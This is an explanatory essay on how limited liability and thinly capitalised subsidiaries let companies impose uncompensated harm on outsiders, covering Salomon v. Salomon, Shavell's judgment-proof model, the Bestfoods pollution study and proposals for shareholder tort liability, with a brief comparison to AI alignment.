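# How limited liability companies can cause harm that no one in them intends, and how far they resemble misaligned AI

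## What a company is in law, and the argument about it

A company is an organisation that the law treats as a person, separate from the people in it. It can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name, and it does not end when those people leave or die. Most business companies also have limited liability, which means that if the company cannot pay what it owes, its owners lose only the money they put in. Legislatures have sometimes granted legal personality without limited liability, so the two are separate features. Together they allow thousands of strangers to own a railway or a chemical works that none of them runs, without risking their homes.

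Some people argue that the same features can lead a company to do serious harm even when its owners, managers and staff mean well. Parts of this argument date back to the 1850s.

### A separate legal person

The leading English authority is *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd*, which the House of Lords decided in November 1896 and which was reported in 1897. Aron Salomon had made boots in London for over thirty years. His sons worked for him and wanted a share of the business, and in 1892 he turned it into a company. The Companies Act of 1862 required seven members, so Salomon, his wife, a daughter and four sons took one share each. The new company then bought the business from him for about £39,000, a price one of the judges thought extravagant. Salomon took most of the payment as 20,000 more £1 shares and £10,000 of debentures, which are loans to a company secured on its assets. He then held 20,001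 of the 20,007 shares.

Then the boot trade slumped. Workers struck, and public bodies split up the contracts that had brought in most of the profit. Salomon and his wife lent the company money. He also borrowed £5,000 from a man named Broderip against the debentures and passed it on to the company. The company still went into liquidation. After Broderip's claim was met, about £1,055 remained, which Salomon claimed as owner of the debentures. The company owed £7,733 to ordinary suppliers and other unsecured creditors, who stood to get nothing.

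The trial judge ordered Salomon to cover those debts himself, reasoning that the company was only Salomon under another name. The Court of Appeal upheld the order because it thought the whole arrangement was a scheme contrary to the purpose of the Act. The Lords reversed both decisions. Lord Halsbury reasoned that if the company was a legal entity, the business belonged to it and not to Salomon, and if it was not, there was nothing that could have acted as Salomon's agent. Lord Macnaghten wrote that the company "is at law a different person altogether from the subscribers", the people who had signed its founding document. He accepted that the business, its managers and the people who took its profits might all be the same as before.

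So the company owned the stock and owed the £7,733. The separation can also hurt shareholders. In 1925 the Lords held that a man who had sold his timber to a company he wholly owned could not claim on fire insurance in his own name when it burned, because the timber was no longer his. And since the company is a different legal person from its members, its contracts, debts and property stay with it when a shareholder sells up or dies.

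Lord Halsbury found nothing dishonest in what Salomon had done, and Salomon himself had lost so much that he brought his appeal as a pauper. The suppliers still lost money, which is a small example of harm that nobody in a company set out to cause.

### Limited liability

The older way for several people to trade together was a partnership, in which each partner is personally liable for all the debts of the business. Suppose ten people each put £1,000 into a venture that fails, leaving no assets and debts of £50,000. If they are partners, they must pay the £50,000 out of their own savings and property, and if nine of them have nothing, the tenth must pay it all. If they are shareholders in a limited company, they each lose their £1,000, and the creditors lose the £50,000.

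Until the nineteenth century, a business that wanted this protection generally had to obtain its own charter, from the state legislature in America or from Parliament or the Crown in England. In 1811 New York passed a statute that let manufacturers incorporate by filing a certificate. *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access* (Hilt, 2017) sets out its terms. The act listed the permitted industries, capped a company's capital at $100,000, and gave it a life of twenty years. It limited shareholders' liability to the extent of their shares. The courts read this as "double liability", meaning that someone who held $100 of stock could lose that and owe up to $100 more. Illinois in 1824 and Michigan in 1837 also let manufacturers incorporate, but left shareholders personally liable for the company's debts.

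The industries on New York's list (textiles, glass, metal and paints) made goods that Americans had mostly imported from England until the trade disputes before the War of 1812. Stephen Bainbridge, a professor of corporate law, infers in *How the Business of Privateering Contributed to the Evolution of Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the legislature was using incorporation as industrial policy. His main example is a New York act of 1814 for privateers, private ships with a government licence to seize enemy vessels. Fitting one out cost about $40,000, and by one estimate 73 percent of those commissioned in 1812 made no profit. Capping investors' losses would let people of moderate means invest despite the risk. Bainbridge found no company formed under the act, so it is evidence only of what legislators expected limited liability to do.

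In Britain, a statute of 1844 allowed companies to incorporate, but without limited liability. The *Limited Liability Act* of August 1855 added that protection for companies with at least 25 members and a set amount of paid-up capital. The *Joint Stock Companies Act 1856* removed most of these conditions. Outside banking and insurance, any seven people with a lawful purpose could register a limited company by signing a memorandum and taking one share each. If the company failed, a shareholder owed only what he had not yet paid on his shares, so someone who had paid £6 on a £10 share could lose £4 more. The same act gave companies "perpetual succession", with no twenty-year term.

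According to Muchlinski (2010), in *Limited liability and multinational enterprises*, the main purpose of the change was to raise capital for large works such as railways. An investor who can lose only a known sum does not need to watch the managers closely or worry about the other shareholders' wealth, so can hold small stakes in companies run by strangers and sell them freely. Muchlinski cites 956 incorporations between 1844 and 1856 and at least 2,479 after that. It is less clear how much of this growth limited liability caused. Chaplin (2016), in *The origins of the 1855/6 introduction of general limited liability in England*, reports that the businessmen and investors who stood to gain showed little enthusiasm at the time, and cites an estimate that limited companies still made up only a tenth of important English firms in 1885. She traces the reform instead to the railway mania, the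 financial crisis of 1847 and the French revolution of 1848, after which John Stuart Mill and others came to see limited liability as a way to give more people a stake in capital.

Limited liability protects shareholders from the company's creditors. Company law usually also protects the company from its shareholders' personal creditors, who cannot seize its property. Lawyers call this entity shielding. A shareholder ordinarily cannot demand his capital back from the company either, and has to find someone to buy his shares. The company's assets therefore stay in the business whatever happens to its shareholders.

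In *Salomon*, Lord Herschell told the unpaid creditors, in effect, that nobody has to trust a limited company and that anyone can look up its capital before doing so. That is a fair answer to a leather merchant deciding whether to sell on credit, but not to someone whose house has been undermined by a company's works. A writer named Cox had already raised this problem in 1856, in a passage that Muchlinski quotes. He objected that a limited company would not be liable beyond the amount of its shares if its works undermined a house or its ship ran down another.

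"Limited liability company" here means any company whose owners can lose only what they invested, including British plcs and US corporations. In the United States, the term refers to one particular form, the LLC. Corporations and LLCs limit their owners' losses in the same way, but a US corporation issues shares and normally has a board of directors. An LLC's owners set most of its internal rules by contract, can run it themselves without a board, and by default pay tax on its profits much as partners would.

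### Who is who

In Salomon's company, one man was the main shareholder, the managing director and a secured creditor. In a large company, different people hold these roles. Shareholders own the shares, elect the directors and receive whatever profit the company pays out. Directors sit on the board, which sets the company's strategy and appoints the senior managers. Managers run the business from day to day, and staff do most of its work. Creditors, such as banks and suppliers, are owed money by the company, and most of them chose to deal with it. Outsiders, such as people who live downstream of a factory or under a flight path, did not. If the company injures them, they may have a claim for damages, and lawyers then call them involuntary creditors.

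Economists call the party for whom something is done the principal and the party who does it the agent. In a large company these pairs form a chain, with directors acting for shareholders, managers for directors and staff for managers. The law uses "agent" more narrowly. Lord Herschell accepted that in a popular sense every company carries on business for its shareholders, but he denied that this makes it their agent in law or makes them answerable for its debts. Computer scientists use "agent" for anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers applies this definition to companies in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), where he points out that a corporation has goals, makes plans and uses its resources to carry them out.

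An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. The usual example of a cost is smoke that drifts from a factory onto the neighbours' washing. Limited liability is not the only source of such costs, since a sole trader with unlimited liability will also tend to ignore the smoke if the law doesn't make him pay for it.

In AI research, alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers, its users or the people it affects want. These groups can want different things, so whether a system is aligned depends on whose wishes are meant. A company that serves its shareholders well can likewise serve its neighbours badly.

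### The argument

With these terms the argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Limited liability leaves part of the harm that a company may do out of its owners' reckoning, because they cannot lose more than they invested.
2. What reaches the managers as the owners' wish is profit, whatever else the owners value.
3. An organisation can act on goals that none of its members would choose, and it can replace members who object.
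4. Competition removes companies that hold back from profitable but harmful conduct.

Therefore serious harm can arise, and persist, without anyone in the company intending it.

The first two premises explain how harm could begin, since the owners do not bear all the losses it causes and the managers receive an instruction that leaves those losses out. The last two explain why it might continue after someone notices it. An employee who protests can lose her job, and a company that reforms can lose its customers to a cheaper rival. A critic who rejects only the fourth premise therefore still has to address harm in industries where competition is weak.

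They also differ in how much support they start with. The first is widely accepted. Akey and Appel note in *The Limits of Limited Liability* that economists have long agreed that the protection can make socially harmful behaviour privately profitable. The size of the effect is still an open question. The second is easy to overstate as a claim that the law compels directors to maximise profit. Kuipers reviews the US cases and concludes that a board may lawfully weigh the interests of employees, the community and the environment, so long as it can justify doing so by the shareholders' long-term interest. So if profit crowds out the owners' other wishes, the explanation must lie partly in whether and how those wishes reach the board.

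The social commentator Herbert Spencer anticipated the third premise in 1855, when he wrote of the railway companies that "the corporate conscience is ever inferior to the individual conscience". He thought that people acting jointly will do what each would shrink from if he felt personally responsible. Chaplin quotes the remark as typical of a worry that many people had about large companies before limited liability became general. Kuipers gives a modern example, Apple's dismissal of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which he takes to show that a large company is a distinct agent from even its most powerful member. But he grants that one could also describe the episode as a political struggle among senior managers, in which case some people at Apple wanted exactly what happened. The case therefore shows that a company can remove almost anyone, but not that it can pursue an aim that nobody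 in it holds.

Kuipers supports the fourth premise by analogy with Darwinian selection, arguing that the corporations that survive are the ones that concentrate on gathering and protecting wealth. Whether the analogy holds depends on how much restraint costs a company in a given trade and whether its rivals can avoid that cost.

In the conclusion, "intending" harm means aiming at it, not just foreseeing it. A manager who knows that a storage tank may leak, but puts off the repair because it would cost more than any likely claim, does not intend the leak and would be glad if it never happened. The argument covers people like him as well as people who know nothing of the risk, and it does not excuse him. The claim is that a company can do great damage even if no one in it is worse than he is.

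The conclusion is also a claim about a tendency. If it is right, a company will tend to do more harm than the same people would in the same trade with their own property at stake and their own names on the decisions. Some companies may still do no serious harm, and companies may do more good than harm overall. Kuipers himself writes that many corporations are responsible and productive, creating wealth and jobs and looking after their customers and communities. The argument also doesn't settle whether the railway would have existed without a company.

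## Limited liability and the losses it leaves with others

The argument starts from the claim that owners who can lose only what they invested will ignore part of the harm their company may do. Economists study this as the judgment-proof problem. A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause, so its victims can win in court and still not be fully compensated. Shavell (1986) set out the standard model in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, and it applies to individuals as well as companies.

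### The judgment-proof firm

Suppose a firm runs a storage depot that may leak. Let H be the harm a leak would do to the neighbours, p the chance of a leak in a given year, and c the yearly cost of a precaution that would prevent it. The average harm per year is p × H, so the precaution is worth taking if c is less than p × H.

The owners do a different sum. Let A be the firm's assets. If the firm owes its neighbours more than A, they can take everything it has and the owners lose A, but no more. The most the owners can lose is therefore the smaller of H and A, and the precaution pays them only if

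c < p × min(H, A).

Suppose a firm with assets (A) of £100,000 has a 1% chance (p) each year of causing £5 million of harm (H), which it could prevent by spending £20,000 a year (c). The expected harm is £50,000 a year, so the precaution would leave everyone together £30,000 better off. But the owners can lose only the firm's £100,000, so the precaution saves them an expected £1,000 a year and costs them £20,000. The table, in thousands of pounds, shows what happens as the firm gets richer.

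| Firm's assets (A) | Expected loss to owners without the precaution | Expected loss left with neighbours | What owners gain by spending 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 49 | −19 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 40 | −10 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0 | 30 |

The precaution breaks even for the owners once assets reach 2,000, and only a firm with assets of 5,000 or more takes the whole harm into account. At a firm with less than 2,000, a manager who honestly compares the price of the precaution with what the company stands to lose will turn it down, even if nobody there wants a leak.

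A sole trader with only 100 in assets would make the same calculation. Limited liability can put rich people in the same position. If the depot's shareholders had 10,000 between them in houses and savings, and neighbours could claim against it, the shareholders would buy the precaution.

Most precautions are a matter of degree, so in Shavell's model the firm chooses how much to spend on care, x. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but by less with each extra pound. The best level of care for everyone together minimises x + p(x)H, the cost of care plus the expected harm. At that level, the last pound spent on care reduces expected harm by one pound. Owners who are indifferent to risk minimise x + p(x)A instead. If A is smaller than H they spend less on care, and if A is small enough they spend nothing.

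The same gap affects which businesses exist. Suppose no precaution is available and the depot earns 30 a year before any accident. Accidents cost the neighbours and owners 50 a year on average, so the depot does more harm than good. The owners of a firm with assets of 100 still expect to keep 29 a year. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant because it cannot lose the billions an accident might cost. Many businesses could owe more than they own. He mentions those liable for nightclub fires, spoiled food, drugs with side effects and oil spills, and one could now add AI developers.

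The severity of the problem depends partly on which liability rule courts apply. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose the precaution cuts the chance of a leak from 1% to 0.4% rather than to zero. It still prevents 30 in expected harm at a cost of 20. Under strict liability, it saves the owners an expected 0.6% of the firm's assets, so they gain from it only if those assets exceed about 3,333. Under negligence, a firm that takes the precaution avoids liability even if a leak occurs, so the owners save the full 1% and gain once assets exceed 2,000.

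A negligence rule therefore gives poorer firms a stronger reason to be careful. But under this rule a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so too many depots may open even if their owners are rich.

Limited liability weakens a firm's reason to insure against such claims. Insurance for the original depot would cost at least 50 a year but would save its owners an expected loss of only 1. The rest of the premium would cover losses that the neighbours would otherwise bear. Shavell finds that owners who are indifferent to risk will buy no cover if the harm exceeds their assets. Owners who dislike risk may buy it, but only if they have enough assets to lose.

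### Rich parents and thin subsidiaries

Company law lets a company own another company and have limited liability as its shareholder. A large company can therefore avoid paying for harm its subsidiary causes, so having the assets to pay may not make it as safe as the table suggests.

Suppose the depot belongs to a company with assets of £1 billion. While the company owns the depot directly, it expects to lose £50,000 a year from leaks and will spend £20,000 to prevent them. It then moves the depot into a new subsidiary with assets of £100,000, perhaps without changing the site or the people who work there. The parent can now lose only that £100,000, so its expected loss falls to £1,000 a year and the precaution no longer pays.

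*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) collected evidence that companies were organizing their businesses to limit their liability for torts. (A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless injury, for which a victim can sue without a contract.) Tobacco and hazardous-waste companies were putting risky activities into separate subsidiaries. Philip Morris said its holding company was meant to insulate each business from the liabilities of the others. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Shell announced that it would use independent contractors to ship crude oil. DuPont's later spin-off of old chemical liabilities raised similar questions.

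They also cite a study by Ringleb and Wiggins, who found that new small firms multiplied faster in hazardous industries than elsewhere between 1967 and 1980. Ringleb and Wiggins took this as a response to rising liability. The study is weaker evidence than the companies' statements, because a count of new firms reveals little about why people founded them, and Ringleb and Wiggins did not report how many were subsidiaries of larger firms.

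A parent company can also have an innocent reason for setting up a subsidiary with little capital. A bank that lends to one line of business may not want to study the others, and a separate company lets it look only at the assets it understands. Managers who set up the depot's subsidiary to get a cheaper loan will weaken the subsidiary's reason to prevent leaks just as surely as if they had wanted to avoid claims.

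Owners who lend a company money instead of buying more shares can further reduce what is left for the people it harms. If the depot has assets of 1,000 and owes 900 on a secured loan, only 100 is left for the neighbours. This holds even if the lender is also the owner, as in Aron Salomon's boot company. In American bankruptcies, secured lenders are paid before people with tort claims, who share what remains with the ordinary creditors.

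Owners can also leave losses with others by closing the company before the harm comes to light. Hansmann and Kraakman note that American states commonly let people sue former shareholders for three to five years after a company dissolves, but a disease can take decades to appear. If the owners have sold the plant piece by piece and divided the money by then, the people who fall ill may have nobody left to sue.

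### Lenders and strangers

Limited liability also puts a bank's money at risk. Suppose a bank has lent the depot 1,000 without security, and a leak would wipe out the loan. But the bank chose to lend and could read the accounts first. It can charge about 10 a year more in interest to cover a 1% chance of losing 1,000, or make the precaution a condition of the loan. Either way, the owners bear the cost of the risk to the bank, and they can lower it by making the depot safer.

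The neighbours cannot do any of this. They may not know the depot exists until it leaks, and they have no loan to withhold. Hansmann and Kraakman would keep limited liability for debts that arise from contracts, because owners and lenders can divide the risk however they like, and a lender can ask the owners for a personal guarantee. When the victim is a stranger, the owners alone decide how much of their property to put at risk.

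Employees and customers are harder to classify because they deal with the company but may know little about its dangers. Hansmann and Kraakman would ask whether people in the victim's position could have judged the risk beforehand and refused to take it. A buyer who could have done so would count as a contract creditor, and a worker whose employer kept quiet about a poisonous dust would count as a stranger.

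Strangers can sometimes insure themselves, as drivers do against being hit by an uninsured driver. This insurance helps pay for their injuries but gives the firm no reason to prevent them.

### The Bestfoods ruling

The model predicts that a company will take less care when its owners have less to lose. This is hard to test because nearly all companies have limited liability, and those without it tend to differ in other ways. Akey and Appel were able to test it using a 1998 US Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. Bestfoods*, which gave some parent companies more protection from claims over their subsidiaries' pollution and left others with roughly the same protection as before.

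The law was the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980, usually called Superfund. Congress passed it after chemicals seeped out of an old industrial dump at Love Canal, near Niagara Falls. The Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) charge the cost of cleaning up a toxic site to its "owners or operators", even long after the site has closed. An average clean-up costs $43 million, and the one at Love Canal took 21 years and cost $400 million, so the bill can easily exceed what a subsidiary owns.

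The Act did not explain when a parent company counted as an operator of its subsidiary's site. The federal appeals courts, each of which covers a group of states called a circuit, came to different answers:

- In the Fourth, Eighth and Ninth Circuits, a parent was liable if it had the power to control the subsidiary, whether or not it used it.
- In the First, Second, Third and Eleventh Circuits, it was liable if it actually controlled the subsidiary, for example by taking part in its daily running.
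- In the remaining circuits, it was liable only if the subsidiary was a sham or the parent had abused the company form in some other way.

In *Bestfoods* the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the two broader tests. After the ruling, a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself. It could appoint the subsidiary's directors, approve its budgets and set its general policies without becoming liable for its clean-up costs. The ruling mainly affected parents whose subsidiaries had plants in the seven circuits that had used the broader tests.

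Akey and Appel used a method called difference-in-differences. If pollution had risen by 8% at the affected plants and by 1% at the others over the same years, they would have attributed the extra 7 percentage points to the ruling. This assumes that, without the ruling, pollution would have changed equally in both groups. Their data covered 1994 to 2003 and came from reports that plants must file with the EPA on each toxic chemical they release. The sample had 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each, and was split almost evenly between affected and unaffected circuits. In the main tests, they compared plants that belonged to the same parent and allowed for nationwide changes in the use of each chemical.

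They found that toxic releases into the ground, the kind that Superfund mainly deals with, rose by 5 to 9 percent at the affected plants relative to the others. At plants whose parents were listed on a stock exchange, they rose by about 17 percent. Releases of chemicals known to harm people rose about as much as releases of other chemicals. Releases into air and water did not change measurably.

The plants' output and employment showed no clear change, but they did less abatement, the work of producing less waste in the first place. Changes to the production process, such as modifying equipment or piping, became 15 to 17 percent less common in the main estimate, and up to 35 percent less common in some versions of the test. Cheaper measures, such as better record-keeping and maintenance schedules, did not change. This fits the model well, since an owner would weigh the cost of a precaution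 like new equipment against a future claim.

The results also differed between rich and poor subsidiaries, as expected from the table above. A parent needs protection from a subsidiary's debts only if the subsidiary cannot pay them. When Akey and Appel divided the plants by credit score, the rise in pollution and the fall in abatement appeared only in the half with lower scores. The effects were also larger where the parent was close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. Akey and Appel warn that affected and unaffected plants differed in several ways within these smaller groups, so the comparisons are less reliable than the main result.

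The share of subsidiaries with a credit score in the high-risk range rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3 percent. Investors seem to have thought the ruling was good for parent companies. Shares in the companies most exposed to it gained roughly 1 percent more than others in the days after the Court heard the case. They did not move on the day of the decision, perhaps because investors had already inferred the result from the judges' questions.

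Good evidence suggests that the ruling caused the rise. The two groups of plants had followed similar trends before 1998. Plants with no parent company, which *Bestfoods* could not have helped, showed no such rise in the affected circuits. Leaving out any one circuit did not change the result, and neither did comparing only neighbouring states.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Most of the records show no ground releases, and the 5 to 9 percent is a change relative to the average of a logarithmic measure, so it does not translate directly into pounds of waste. Plants report their own releases, although the EPA audits them and can fine a company for false figures. The study measures pollution, not the illness or damage that followed. Akey and Appel say they cannot determine whether the ruling did more harm than good overall, which would require counting any benefits of letting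 parent companies invest more freely.

The study also does not compare limited liability with its absence. Every parent company had limited liability before the ruling, which removed an exception that had applied to some of them. Other environmental laws still applied to working plants. Removing limited liability altogether might have a larger or smaller effect, and the effect might differ for individual shareholders, who have less say than a parent company over what a company does.

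The data cannot show what anyone at these companies was thinking either. Some managers may have read the ruling and cancelled a new filter. Others may only have seen that a request for equipment no longer met the usual test for spending. The argument about unintended harm relies on the second kind of manager, but both kinds would produce the same results in the study.

### When shareholders had more to lose

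Some companies have raised money from the public without full limited liability. Hansmann and Kraakman, drawing on a survey by the legal scholar Phillip Blumberg, report that England had almost 1,000 joint stock companies by 1844, some with thousands of shareholders, each liable for all of the company's debts. They also report that Massachusetts did not adopt limited liability until 1830 and Rhode Island until 1849, but that neither seems to have fallen behind neighbours that adopted it earlier.

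From 1849 until 1931, California had a milder rule, called pro rata liability, under which each shareholder owed part of the company's unpaid debts in proportion to his shares. Someone with 2 percent of the shares would owe 2 percent of whatever the company could not pay, and would not have to cover for other shareholders who had no money. The rule also applied to companies from other states that did business in California. The state's industry grew considerably over that period.

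American banks were another exception. Federal law and most states imposed double liability on their shareholders until the 1930s, much as courts had for New York manufacturers under the act of 1811. Courts developed a procedure for collecting from all of a failed company's shareholders, including those in other states, in a single action.

These cases show that some people will buy shares without full limited liability. They are weaker evidence that the rules worked as the judgment-proof model predicts, since a bank or a mining company could survive under double or pro rata liability without being any more careful. Claims by injured strangers were also rare at the time, and shareholders mostly risked having to pay the company's suppliers and depositors.

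Nearly every state gave these rules up, which could suggest that they did harm. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that legislators were mostly thinking about contracts, for which limited liability makes sense, and applied the same rule to injuries without much thought. That is plausible for a period when few accidents could bankrupt a large company, but it is still a guess. Hansmann and Kraakman also concede that nobody had yet gathered enough evidence to say how the older rules affected companies' behaviour.

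### Whether shareholders should pay for injuries

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel gave the best-known defence of limited liability in *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (1985). They first argue that without it, stock market investors who might each have to pay all of a company's debts would need to watch its managers and one another's wealth.

Without limited liability, a share would be worth less to a rich person than to a poor one with the same information, because the rich person would have more to lose. Its price would then no longer depend only on the company's prospects. Spreading savings over many companies, as investors are usually advised to do, would become dangerous, since any one of the companies could ruin the investor. Limited liability removes these problems and makes it cheaper for companies to raise money.

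Easterbrook and Fischel accept that most of these benefits disappear when the shareholder is a parent company. A parent that owns all the shares has to watch its subsidiary anyway, and there is no market in the shares to protect. Their defence therefore gives little support to the thin subsidiary with the leaking depot, or to the protection that *Bestfoods* strengthened.

Hansmann and Kraakman argue that, even for listed companies, Easterbrook and Fischel's reasoning applies mainly to joint and several liability, the partnership rule that lets a victim collect the whole debt from any partner. Their own proposal, which is closer to California's rule, would make shareholders liable only for torts, and only in proportion to the shares they hold.

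Suppose a hotel fire causes $200 million more damage than the hotel company can pay. A rich investor owns 5 percent of the company, and two hotel-keepers with no other money own the rest. Under the partnership rule, the investor might have to pay all $200 million. Under the pro rata rule, she would pay $10 million. Her liability would not depend on the hotel-keepers' wealth, so she wouldn't need to watch them, and her share would be worth about the same to anyone who could pay the $10 million. But the victims would not recover the other $190 million.

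The sums would usually be smaller for an ordinary saver. Hansmann and Kraakman consider a bad case in which a listed company owes victims five times what it was worth. Someone who had put 5 percent of a $100,000 portfolio into that company would lose $25,000, including the $5,000 she had invested. They compare this loss of a quarter of her portfolio to an ordinary fall in the market. She could avoid much of the risk by spreading her money more widely.

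A rule like this has to specify when someone must own shares to be liable, since shareholders would rush to sell when they heard of an explosion. Hansmann and Kraakman would hold liable anyone who owned shares when victims filed their claims, when managers learned that claims were very likely, or when the company dissolved with no successor, whichever came first. Later buyers would not be liable.

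They expect that some small companies would close because they could not afford enough insurance and their owners would not risk their own property. They count this as an advantage. If a company can stay in business only because it will not have to pay the people it injures, those people are in effect subsidising it.

Joseph Grundfest, a law professor at Stanford, replied in 1992 that the capital markets would defeat the proposal. He expected arbitrage, in which traders would profit because the same share would cost some people more to hold than others. Suppose each share in a chemical company carries an expected bill of £2 for future injuries. An American pension fund will take £2 off what it offers. A foreign investor whom American courts cannot reach can ignore that bill and outbid the fund. If enough such buyers exist, they will end up with the shares of the most dangerous companies.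 The share price will then stop reflecting the harm, and victims will have nobody to collect from.

Hansmann and Kraakman anticipated part of this problem. They thought courts in one American state could collect from shareholders in another, but accepted that a foreign country might refuse to help and become a home for hazardous companies. They proposed barring companies based in such countries from some kinds of business, or requiring them to post a bond or carry very large insurance. That could work for a company with a plant in the United States, but it works less well when an American company has foreign shareholders, which is easier to arrange.

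The disagreement is therefore about how much money investors hold beyond the courts' reach and how willing they are to put it into dangerous companies. Neither side could measure this without trying the rule. Hansmann and Kraakman claim only that the burden of proof should fall on those who defend limited liability for torts.

Asbestos is the main counterexample to a more basic objection, that the problem is imaginary because large companies rarely fail while still owing money to people they have injured. Eleven large asbestos companies had gone bankrupt by 1991. One of them, Johns-Manville, put most of its value into a $1.7 billion fund for victims, which ran out after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims. The remaining claims were worth an estimated $6 billion. Akey and Appel also cite several chemical and metals companies that went bankrupt owing billions in clean-up costs, of which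 the EPA recovered a fraction.

Counting bankruptcies may also miss some of these losses. If a company worth $3 billion does $10 billion of damage, victims who know they cannot get more than $3 billion may accept $2.5 billion to avoid a trial. The company then survives without going bankrupt, but the victims are left with $7.5 billion in losses.

### Partial remedies

Courts can already make shareholders pay in some cases, such as when owners have used a company for fraud or treated its money as their own. Lawyers call this piercing the corporate veil. The trial judge who ordered Salomon to pay his company's suppliers was attempting something similar. But the parent of a thinly funded subsidiary that keeps proper accounts is hard to hold liable this way, since American courts rarely pierce the veil for lack of money alone. A survey of cases cited by Hansmann and Kraakman found that judges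 sometimes pierced the veil of companies with a few owners, but never that of a listed company.

Legislators could go further and make parents liable for all wholly owned subsidiaries. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that parents might then avoid the rule by selling 5 percent of each subsidiary to the public. A rule that also covered majority-owned subsidiaries would be harder to avoid, although a parent could still hire an independent contractor, as Shell planned to.

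Compulsory insurance makes an insurer responsible for the whole harm. If the depot's insurer can check for the precaution, it will charge about 50 a year without it and almost nothing with it. The owners will then spend 20 on the precaution to save about 50 on the premium, whatever the firm's assets, as long as the firm can afford the premium.

If the insurer cannot check whether the firm has taken the precaution, the firm pays the same premium either way. A firm with assets of 100 would not have taken the precaution even without insurance. A firm with assets of 3,000 would have taken it without insurance, because it stood to save 30, but has no reason to once it is fully covered. Insuring the larger firm therefore makes its neighbours less safe, though more likely to receive compensation. Shavell thinks this is more likely with precautions such as staff training than with equipment, which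 an inspector can see.

The amount of cover matters too. Hansmann and Kraakman asked the American insurer Aetna about its policies for ordinary businesses in 1990. About a third had a limit near $300,000 per accident, a third near $500,000 and a third near $1 million, and only a tenth of firms had bought further cover. A legal minimum at that level would cover only a small part of the losses from a disaster costing tens of millions.

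Another option is to allow only firms with a minimum amount of assets to do dangerous work. Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this can shut out firms that ought to be allowed in. In an earlier paper, he gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but is unlikely to, so the expected harm is about $100,000. A firm that could pay $100,000 and still make a profit is worth having, even if it lacks the $2 million in assets that the law might require.

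Governments can also require the precaution. This works regardless of who owns the depot or how much money they have, as long as the regulator knows about the danger and can tell whether the firm has complied. A firm that obeys still pays nothing for any harm the precaution doesn't prevent, so it may open a depot that is not worth its risks.

Shavell considers criminal penalties as a last resort, since a manager with little money to lose may still fear prison, but he notes that they are costly to impose. They also usually require the court to find someone at fault, which may be difficult if the harm came from a series of budgets that each looked reasonable to the person who signed it.

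## When managers serve the owners faithfully and others are harmed

A depot manager who turns down a £20,000 precaution because it would save the owners only £1,000 is doing what they pay him to do. Most economic research on how companies go wrong has looked at managers who serve themselves at the owners' expense. The usual remedy for that is closer supervision, which does little for the depot's neighbours, because the manager who puts them at risk is already serving the owners faithfully.

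### Misaligned principals

Here, a principal is misaligned if its instructions harm people outside the relationship when the agent follows them faithfully. One way to test for this is to ask whether the harm would still happen under a completely loyal, honest and competent manager. If it would, the instructions are at fault.

The harm has to fall on people who neither agreed to it nor are compensated for it, so a factory that pays its neighbours enough to put up with the smoke does not count. The principal does not have to want the harm, or even know about it. An order to raise profits is enough if the most profitable process pollutes.

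The phrase is not a settled term of company law. It differs from the similar-sounding "principal costs", which *Principal Costs* uses for the costs that arise when investors, rather than managers, exercise control over a firm.

Lawyers have long known about this problem, though. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that agency law deals with third parties as well as principals and agents. If it always favoured principals, they could keep the good bargains their agents made and disown the bad ones. But its protections for third parties mainly cover people who do business with the agent. Someone who lives next to the depot has to rely on injury law, where limited liability leaves gaps. *Aligned with Whom* (2022) makes a similar distinction for AI systems, between the operator's goals and society's.

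"Principals" here means the shareholders, as it does in economics. In law, managers are agents of the company itself, according to Open Casebook's *The Basic Corporate Law Problem & Solutions*. Shareholders may not want what managers think they want, and much of the harm discussed below depends on that difference.

### Three explanations for the same leak

Suppose the depot leaks because nobody paid for the precaution. Perhaps the owners approved the money and the manager spent it on his office instead. Perhaps the owners knew about the danger and preferred to keep the money. Or perhaps they would gladly have paid, but the manager never asked because he assumed that shareholders want only the highest financial return.

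Jensen and Meckling (1976) gave the standard account of the manager who spends the money on his office in *Theory of the Firm*. They treat owners and manager as principal and agent under a contract that lets the manager make some decisions. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The principal can spend money on monitoring, which includes budgets, operating rules and pay schemes as well as watching the agent. The agent can spend money on bonding, meaning guarantees that he will behave. Some of his decisions will still not be the best ones for the principal, and Jensen and Meckling call the resulting cost the residual loss.

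Agency costs are the sum of all three. If the owners pay £5,000 a year for monitoring, the manager spends £1,000 on guarantees, and his decisions still leave the owners £4,000 worse off, the agency costs are £10,000.

This sum includes only costs to the owners or the manager, so it omits the neighbours' expected loss of £49,000 a year from leaks. The omission is not an error in the theory, since Jensen and Meckling confined themselves to the contracts between a company's top managers and the people who finance it. But the theory became the main way of thinking about companies in general. Hill (2024), in *Hidden Fallacies in the Agency Theory of the Corporation*, argues that focusing on self-serving managers can lead people to overlook other problems, including harm to outsiders. She recalls an older school of thought, rejected by the agency theorists, that saw managers as "corporate statesmen"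 with broad powers to serve the public.

Suppose the depot's manager lives nearby and buys the precaution without telling the owners. It costs £20,000 and saves them £1,000, so by Jensen and Meckling's definition the other £19,000 is a residual loss. If the owners then bring in an auditor or tie his bonus to profit, and he cancels the precaution, the monitoring has worked as they intended but the neighbours are in more danger.

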